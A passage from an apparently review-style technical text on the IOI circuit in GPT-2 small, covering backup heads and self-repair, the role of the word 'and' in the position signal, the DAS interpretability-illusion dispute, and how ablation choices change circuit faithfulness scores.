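| Head | Class, according to Ahmad and colleagues | Slope γ | Standard error | Fits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
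| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

Seven heads fit, and all seven have negative slopes. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as expected from copy suppression. The seven include head 10.0, one of the three original name movers, which therefore partly compensates for the other two. They also include head 11.6, which is not on Wang and colleagues' list of backup heads.

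The three other heads failed in two ways. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded as λ changed. Head 11.10 responded, but its contribution fell and then rose again. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was getting the signal mostly through 10.7, which was itself changing. When they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, 11.10's response became almost perfectly straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. The fix is convincing for 11.10, though they made it after seeing the failure.

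The flat heads are a bigger problem for the rule as an account of backups, because the rule has its weakest support among the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. Two of them, 10.1 and 10.6, are flat. A third, 10.10, has one of the smallest slopes that passed, and the test cannot be applied to the fourth, 9.0, because it is in the same layer as the two name movers. The larger slopes belong to heads like 11.2, which favours "John", and 10.2, which copies both names.

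The design of the test may explain this. With a swapped signal, 9.6 and 9.9 still copy a name, but the wrong one. A head that responds to whether *any* name has been copied would show no change, yet it could respond strongly when an ablation stops the copying. Wang and colleagues ablated 10.0 as well as 9.6 and 9.9, while the IOI test varied only 9.6 and 9.9 and never stopped them from copying. The test therefore cannot rule out that 10.1 and 10.6 are backups in the original sense.

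The predictions at ½ and −½ were good for these heads, with only two of forty averages more than two standard errors off. But these values lie between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve through the same points might do as well, and in the four larger models a slightly curved line did better than a straight one. The count of seven also depends on how the test is set up. With a different convention for the reference point, all ten heads pass. Without the measurements at λ = 1, two of the ten stop passing, and a head in layer 8 passes even though the signal cannot reach it. Finally, a head with a negative slope can still favor "Mary" overall. For example, a head with own = 0.8 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.3 in the intact model, which is less than it would contribute without the name movers.

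Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide independent evidence that opposition can be part of a model's normal operation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. When they amplified or weakened the earlier layer's output, the correction changed almost in proportion. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot drive the IOI heads.

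### Spare parts or counterweights

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describing the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect from two paths joined by OR.

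However, a straight line predicts the same thing. Suppose the name movers contribute 2 and a later head contributes 0.5 − 0.5λ. Ablating the name movers lowers the total by only 1.5, because the later head's contribution rises from 0 to 0.5. Ablating only the later head leaves the total unchanged. Ablating both lowers it by 2, more than the two separate losses combined.

Gong and colleagues turned their view into a search method. They measure how much ablating each head changes the model's output, then rank heads by how much this effect grows when the name movers are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight published backup heads, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. The result is specific to the name movers, since the score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three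 heads that did similar damage.

They also ablated the name movers while holding the heads they had found at their normal outputs. The logit difference dropped sharply, so changes in these heads account for much of the repair. This does not show that the heads were dormant before the ablation, because holding an already active counterweight at its normal output would also keep its contribution from rising.

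The high score is less independent than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight heads by a similar test, which measured their direct effect after the same ablation. Gong and colleagues report that a measure close to this original test scores 0.971, higher than their own. Both results mainly show that similar experiments identify the same heads.

The two methods give different results for some heads. The unit in the worked example, with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, has an effect on the logit difference of size 0.3 before the ablation and 0.2 after it. A search for growing effects would miss this unit, even though it offsets 0.5 of the loss. Heads like 10.7 behave the same way. Ranking by growth suits the search for backups, but it can miss a large part of self-repair.

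A dormant head would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, whereas a counterweight would respond to every small reduction, so measurements between the intact model and a full ablation can help distinguish them. For the seven heads that fit the rule, these measurements favour gradual change. They do not settle the question for 10.1 and 10.6, which did not respond to the swap, and 9.0 and 9.7 could not be tested this way.

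Rushing and Nanda offer a third possibility that fits the flat heads better. They observed backup heads moving names in ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names too. On this view, both groups can do the same job, but the earlier heads usually do it first and leave a signal that it is done. Rushing and Nanda call the general idea iterative inference and consider it speculative. They note that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have such replacements.

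The difference between negative and backup heads is well supported. They write in opposite directions and change their attention in opposite ways when the name movers are active. There is much less reason to treat "backup" as a type of head, because the eight backup heads behave in four different ways, at least some of them move names on other text, and a regular name mover also compensates for its neighbours. The label is still useful for describing what a head does after a specified intervention. For example, 10.1 and 10.6 count as backups when all three name movers are ablated, but of these three heads only 11.6 counts as one when the signal from two of the name movers is swapped.

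## What information do the heads pass to one another?

The S-Inhibition heads pass two signals to the name movers. The token signal is the repeated name itself ("John"), and the position signal indicates where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues found both in 2022 and showed that the position signal matters more, but they did not know how the model encodes it. Later work suggests that the position signal depends largely on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and".

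### Separating the name from its position

On a normal prompt, both signals steer the name movers away from the first "John", so their effects are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the output of the four S-Inhibition heads from a different prompt into the normal one. For example, if the normal prompt is "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the patched output could come from "John and Mary … John gave a drink to", which repeats the same name but has its first occurrence in the other position. The table shows all six combinations with example names.

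| Prompt that supplies the signals | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Anna and Peter … Peter | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Peter and Anna … Peter | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

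Inverting the token signal halves the lead of "Mary", while inverting the position signal makes the model prefer "John". Wang and colleagues summarised the results in a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is inverted, and an unrelated token signal counts as 0. All six measured values are 0.14 to 0.45 above the formula's predictions, so the formula seems to leave out a small constant push towards "Mary". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the two signals and this formula as its reference model of IOI.

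The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate token heads. When Wang and colleagues gave these heads an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-Inhibition heads directly. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect.

They also tried prompts with a longer opening, which shifts every name to a later position. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal is not a name's absolute position. They guessed that it was mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John", but did not settle the question.

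### The word "and"

Finding out what information the heads pass to one another required a way to look inside a head's output. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error term. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few directions at a time, so each direction, called a feature, often stands for something a person can describe. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the autoencoders usually used for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, about 32 times the number of entries in the model's own vectors.

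Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 small. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's induction heads, they set one feature at a time to zero on IOI prompts. Three features noticeably affected the logit difference, and all three responded to repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

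People can misread features, so Kissane and colleagues tested the idea again without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with the output from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the difference after zeroing these outputs.

- One set of prompts had new names, an extra opening and extra text between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93%.
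- The other set only changed "and" to "alongside". The model retained 43%.

The 93% result rules out distance as the main signal, because the extra text changes the distance. The 43% result is evidence against a simple count of names, because the first name is still first when "alongside" joins them. But Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that the signal depends *solely* on which side of "and" a name is on, and 43% is a lot to retain without that word. Their test also leaves out the duplicate token heads, which are in layers 0 and 3.

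None of this could have shown up on the standard IOI prompts, because all 15 templates join the two names with "and", so the first name is always the one before it. *MIB* describes the position signal as first or second, which gives the right answer on these prompts under either interpretation.

### One set of heads, two routes

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also found features for "and" and traced how later heads use them. They compared one ABBA prompt, where the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), with one BABA prompt, where the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John … Mary").

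On the BABA prompt, they describe these steps:

1. At "Mary", a feature marks a name that follows "and".
2. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and", and writes a feature for it.
3. At "to", this information directs the name movers to the name that follows "and".

On the ABBA prompt, the induction heads detect a feature on "went", the word after the first "John". This feature indicates that a pair of the form "X and Y" came just before. The name movers then respond to a different feature on "Mary", which marks the first mention of a seemingly important person or thing.

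This suggests an answer to the 2022 paper's question of how an induction head's output can point to the first "John". On the BABA prompt, the output may not need to point there, because if "and" followed the repeated name, the other name must come after "and".

The evidence for two separate routes is weak because it comes from only one prompt per order. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it may not generalise. They say the two circuits consist of completely different features, but their appendix lists several that play the same role in both, such as those for the names. They also report close agreement with the published heads, although three of the ten heads they name (3.2, 4.1 and 7.6) are not in the 2022 circuit. The role of "and" has much better support, because Kissane and colleagues tested it by intervention.

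Other researchers looked for this information in the model's weights. Franco (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that the features heads use to communicate on IOI often occupy only a few singular vectors of a head's attention matrix, the separate directions into which the matrix can be divided. *Talking Heads* (2024) compared the weights linking the S-Inhibition heads to name mover 9.9 with how much those heads actually inhibit it.

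### How a patch can open an unused path

If a message occupies a single direction in an activation, a researcher can patch just that direction from prompt A into prompt B:

patched activation = B's activation + (*a* − *b*) × **v**

Here **v** is a direction of length 1, and *a* and *b* are the amounts of it in the two activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains **v** until the patch has the desired effect on the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can have this effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

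Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first records the order of the names, but no later component uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on every prompt. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0).

| Patched from A into B | Result | Number that later components read |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
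| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Prompt A contains 0.71 of the diagonal direction and prompt B contains −0.71, so the patch adds 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to B's activation. The prompts differ only in the first number, but the patch uses that difference to change the second as well, which neither prompt does. Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected and the second dormant. They call it an interpretability illusion to conclude from the changed answer that the model stores name order along the diagonal.

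They tested this on IOI's position signal, because it should have only two values and the 2022 circuit shows where it is. They trained one direction in the residual stream at the token "to" after layer 8, which is after the S-Inhibition heads write and before the name movers read. They trained another in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which has no known role in the circuit. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

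The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its normal value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Location | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is the part that the name movers' queries cannot read. Patching the learned MLP direction nearly halves the model's lead, but most of this effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP slightly *helps* the model. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

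The residual stream direction passed the paper's checks. It resembles the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a similarity of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0.03. The S-Inhibition heads also write to it. The paper is best known for its warning, but it also provides good evidence that GPT-2 small carries the position signal along one direction.

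### The reply from the developers of the method

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, obtained similar results on IOI but rejected the word "illusion".

One of their objections is that the MLP direction hardly works, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, but Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. The direction also reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, from about 3.5 to 1.9, so "Mary" went from 33 times as likely as "John" to about 6.5 times. This effect is substantial, even though "Mary" usually remains the more likely answer.

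Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, only 20% of its effect remained, so the test would classify it as illusory.

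The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to that length restores the full effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that it would make the problem worse. If *x* rises by 1, the rescaled patch adds 0.4 to the second number and 0.2 to the third, and 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. The test is still unreliable in this toy network, as Wu and colleagues say, but for a different reason than they give, because the illusory direction also keeps its full effect after the same correction. The IOI result has independent support, since patching the entire MLP does not reproduce the effect of the learned direction.

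The rest of the dispute is about what an intervention should show. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that can change the answer as a fact about the network's geometry, and for them a convincing example would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does without the intervention. Their standard is more appropriate for grading circuits, because a circuit is a claim about how the model normally produces its answers.

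Both groups place the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues' learned direction changed the answer in 70% of cases. When Wu and colleagues tried single heads in that layer, the answer changed in 0% of cases, and with S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together it changed in less than 20%. They concluded that the signal is spread across all the heads. That may overstate the spread, because their measure counts only changed answers and ignores smaller contributions, and because the other two S-Inhibition heads are in layer 7.

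### What learned directions add

Two studies from 2026 give ways to measure the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-number example, the diagonal contributes 1, the opposite diagonal −1, and the whole activation 0. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the entire activation only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect, and training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions.

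By this measure, Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction exceeds the whole MLP by about 55 percentage points. Their residual stream direction exceeds the whole stream by 17 points, so even this validated direction probably gets some of its strength from training. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call such an excess an illusion.

Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 small. The pathways were inactive on all their test prompts. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", DAS relied mainly on a planted pathway in 81–100% of its successes when the pathway could push neurons outside their normal range.

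In unmodified GPT-2 small, only 0.3% of successful DAS patches on IOI relied heavily on neurons outside that range. This is less reassuring than it sounds because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had also found little trouble, rather than the neurons inside an MLP. Their check also caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway changed the answer while keeping every neuron within its normal range.

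### Old heads, new labels

The head-level route from the induction heads through the S-Inhibition heads to the name movers still holds, as does the finding that position matters more than the name. Two steps need new descriptions. The induction heads seem to pass on what surrounded the first "John", particularly "and", rather than a distance or a pointer. The main signal from the S-Inhibition heads steers attention away from one of two places in the sentence, whatever name is there, so "drop any name that occurs twice" describes them poorly.

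The labels also describe only what heads do on IOI. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. Backup name mover 10.2, for example, also helps to copy digits and complete web addresses.

Even heads with the same label can differ. Induction head 5.5 responds strongly when a single token repeats, while head 5.1 responds mostly when a sequence of two or more tokens repeats. An IOI prompt repeats just one name, which may be why 5.5 is in the published circuit and 5.1 is not.

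## How much does the IOI circuit's score depend on the test?

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Later tests of the same circuit, on the same kind of prompt, gave averages from 22% to about 150% when researchers changed only how they ablated the rest of the model. Some of this disagreement points to faults in the circuit. The rest arises because researchers must choose what information the ablation should leave in place, and the score means something different for each choice.

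### Six choices behind one percentage

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation. The paper compares seven earlier studies, and no two made all six in the same way.

| Choice | Common options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads |
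| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, activation from another prompt, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | Keep a head everywhere, or only at the positions in the circuit | Only at those positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

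Miller and colleagues varied three of these for the IOI circuit. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100%. In a forum post about the work, they put the average close to 150%.

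The edge result is awkward because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections. Ablating only heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit. The previous token heads, for example, can still write directly to the name movers. The 87% score is therefore for a larger circuit than the published one. With only the published connections intact, the lead of "Mary" is about 150% of its size in the full model, which is further from 100% than 87% is.

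The score also rises with the size of the reference set used for the averages. Wang and colleagues' set had about seven prompts per sentence template, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still points towards particular wrong names instead of removing the information as intended. The score is also higher for prompts that mention the subject first than for those that mention the indirect object first.

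### Averages and single prompts

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 1. The circuit's average is 2.5 and the model's is 2.75, so the circuit recovers 91%. But if we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gives much higher scores for the IOI circuit.

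Both methods are still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages first, subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from both averages, and then divides. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates a fraction for each prompt and averages the fractions. It calls faithfulness "notoriously fragile".

The second method gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers one name to the other. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%, and Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers are weak evidence about the circuit. The spread among ordinary prompts is more worrying, since the middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots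 the model's logit difference on some prompts and undershoots it on others.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the test. The Docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers, who resampled whole heads at all token positions, reported that it was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full four-layer transformer. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave far better scores than resample ablation, and keeping heads only at the published positions lowered the scores sharply.

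In the other case, a larger model must predict whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left it with about 33% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced both the ablated model and the circuit to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about a different sport and pointed to a wrong answer. This does not refute the original work on the circuit, which aimed only to find where the model recalls the fact.

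### What each replacement leaves in place

Miller and colleagues argue that some of the six choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of edges, researchers should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, they should ablate at those positions. They see no such rule for the replacement value, and they conclude that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone chooses the ablation.

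Their example is a tiny transformer made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a network's weights, so researchers know exactly how the network works. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". To do this, an attention head needs the position of each letter, which it receives through one edge from the input. Because the positions are the same in every string, resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the edge look essential. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

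The choice of ablation had already affected a comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues graded three algorithms against the edges required under zero ablation, although all three algorithms used resample ablation. None fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues made all three algorithms work on edges and graded them against the edges required under resample ablation instead. All three then recovered the edges perfectly.

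For IOI, the corresponding question is whether the circuit should include whatever part of the model predicts that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it. Mean ablation over prompts with unrelated names preserves it, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. In the forum discussion, a commenter objected that a mean over ordinary web text would remove the information as well as zero ablation does, and the authors agreed that their wording was imprecise. A description of mean ablation therefore needs to specify the prompts used to compute the mean.

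The commenters also argued that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough, and that mean ablation may be useful only as an approximation to resample ablation that takes less compute. The authors replied that the two take the same compute and that resampling biases the model towards one particular wrong output. One commenter had been thinking of a procedure that takes more compute, which resamples many times and averages the model's *outputs*, whereas mean ablation averages the *activations*. Suppose an ablated component outputs 1 on half the reference prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component passes on positive values but turns negative ones into 0. Averaging the outputs gives 0.5. Mean ablation gives 0, because it feeds the later component the mean, 0, which no reference prompt produces. A single resample gives either 0 or 1.

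Deleting a component and replacing its signal with an opposite one can also lead to different conclusions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which patching any one of several components flips the decision, but ablating any one of them in the weights does not. For instance, two components might each contribute 1 towards "yes", with a constant −0.5 added to their sum. Removing one component leaves a total of 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". Replacing its signal with −1 from a "no" prompt gives −0.5, so the answer becomes "no". No component compensates for the removed one, although the result looks like self-repair.

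### Half the logit difference under causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, a researcher first states which property of the input each part of a circuit responds to. The researcher then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same property. For example, if a part supposedly detects even numbers, the researcher replaces its activation on one even number with its activation on another. The researcher also replaces all activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is correct, the model's output should not change.

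Variengien, one of the IOI circuit's discoverers, later ran a simple test of it, using the real prompt for every path in the circuit and a prompt with random names for every other path. This tests whether the published paths are enough to perform the task, but not whether each head has the role described in the 2022 paper.

With all the MLPs left available, as in the original work, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across prompts. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", on about one prompt in five. The average is less uncertain, with a standard error of only about 6 points over 100 samples. When a stricter version of the test kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, the score fell to 22%.

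Variengien gave two reasons why 50% is so much lower than 87%. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation here, and scrubbing isolates paths instead of whole heads. He still thought the circuit was among the best small sets of paths for describing IOI, but he also thought many other paths matter. The result lowered his opinion of the explanation, though not enough for him to strongly question the paper's claims.

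His second reason is hard to reconcile with the edge ablations. When Miller and colleagues also isolated the published connections, the score rose. Neither test shows why the results differ, and the two treated the rest of the model differently. But 87% is clearly not an upper limit on the score under stricter tests.

### A circuit that becomes complete by losing a part

The definitions in the 2022 paper also have problems that don't depend on the measurements. In a forum post, Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, describe a model that adds together the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly by itself. The other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel out, but either one without the other makes the answer wrong.

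| Circuit | Score | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit with A and −1 is incomplete, and removing a node makes it complete, which is odd for a criterion meant to detect missing parts. This happens because Wang and colleagues' definition compares the circuit with the model after every possible removal, including removing nothing. Every unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra node.

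Minimality has a different flaw, which is that it tests nodes one at a time. The full model passes, although A alone does equally well, because removing only −1 or only +1 spoils the result. If a researcher treats the two as a single node, the full model is no longer minimal, even though its computation is the same.

Niels and Iván assume zero ablation. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation would replace each constant with itself, which would leave the model's output unchanged. But the same problem can arise with mean ablation if two components respond to the names and their effects cancel, as the effects of the name movers and negative heads partly do.

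A alone isn't obviously the better circuit either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the important components must produce the output no matter which of the others are included with them. Adding only −1 to A breaks the answer, so −1 and +1 would both count as important. Niels and Iván find a similar ambiguity in backup heads. A circuit must include all of them to meet the completeness criterion, and Niels and Iván call this a design decision that one can argue for or against.

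### Statistical tests on six circuits

A score of 87% also lacks a reference point, since it does not show how well a random circuit would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore designed statistical tests and applied them to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

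- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the model about half the time. Shi and colleagues accepted anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

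| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (complete a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Docstring circuit's reported pass on the minimality test is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing. The paper reports the IOI circuit's failures consistently.

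The IOI circuit came closest to equivalence of the four discovered circuits, outscoring the model on 24% of prompts, compared with 3–10% for the others. This test counts only which of the two scores higher, so a circuit can fail it and still approximate the model well. A circuit that is always 0.01 below the model fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. The minimality result is easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, without affecting faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness went up and down instead of steadily falling, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative heads.

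The IOI circuit did much better against random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But the measured damage also depends on the ablation method. With resample ablation, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the IOI circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

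### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation can hurt a model in two ways. It deletes information, as intended, but the replacement value may also pass misleading information to later components, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. On IOI, the median head or MLP's effect under this method was only 33% of its effect under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation.

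The published IOI circuit looks much better when tested with optimal ablation than with other ablations. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of about the same size and measured how far each circuit's predictions were from the full model's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit's error was 29% lower than the published circuit's. With the other ablations, the searches found circuits with even fewer edges and errors 84–85% lower than the published circuit's.

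This result supports the circuit only if optimal ablation is the right test. Li and Janson argue that it is, partly on the grounds that a good ablation should give the published circuits good scores because they "arguably capture the important components", so their argument can't also count as evidence for the circuits. Their method also fits the replacement values to the task, and the values depend on the objective used to fit them. *MIB* offers the same technique but chooses the constants to predict the task's text, whereas Li and Janson choose them to match the original model's output.

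### Is the circuit wrong, or the score?

The published circuit specifies edges and token positions, so the fairest available test respects both. On that test, the circuit is wrong in its details because it produces too large a logit difference and includes unnecessary edges. Its score also varies widely across prompts, which is another fault, since a circuit that captured the mechanism would behave like the model on each prompt.

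Differences in the circuit's score between zero, mean and resample ablation are weaker evidence against it. Each method tests the circuit on a slightly different task, and the 2022 paper did not claim that the circuit could do all of them. The 87% score is best understood as the result of one experiment, not as the percentage of the mechanism that researchers have explained. It is comparable only with scores from the same procedure.

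Some of the spread may come from the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, so no fixed list of edges is equally important on every prompt. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, the circuit they found depended on how much random noise they added to the input. They recommend varying the intervention and reporting how the circuit changes.

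Other results change little when the ablation method changes. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for the IOI backup heads with zero, mean, resampled and random replacement values, and the search scored between 0.941 and 0.974 out of 1 with all four. A high score only requires ranking the right heads near the top of a list, which is less demanding than matching the model's logit difference.

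The faithfulness score a circuit must reach can also determine which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of a normally trained model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. When the required score is 70%, the normal model's circuit is smaller. At 90%, the normal model's circuit needs 4,000 edges and the other model's needs 1,000. At 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000.

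Researchers have not settled on a standard ablation since 2024. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, after early trials in which even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to meet. It argues that unrealistic activations usually lower a circuit's score, so mean ablation is unlikely to inflate the score. The IOI circuit is a reason to be cautious about this argument, because overshoots and undershoots can cancel when scores are averaged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the edges outside a circuit, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, papers often still omit the replacement value, the metric or the reference prompts.

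## Does the IOI circuit explain other prompts and the model's mistakes?

The published IOI circuit explains other prompts and the model's mistakes much less well than it explains an average IOI prompt. On prompts that repeat "Mary" as well as "John", the circuit favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. On prompts where the model favors the wrong name, the circuit usually favors the right one. The choice of ablation affects all these results, so the comparisons below mostly keep the ablation fixed and change the prompts.

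### When the circuit does better than the model

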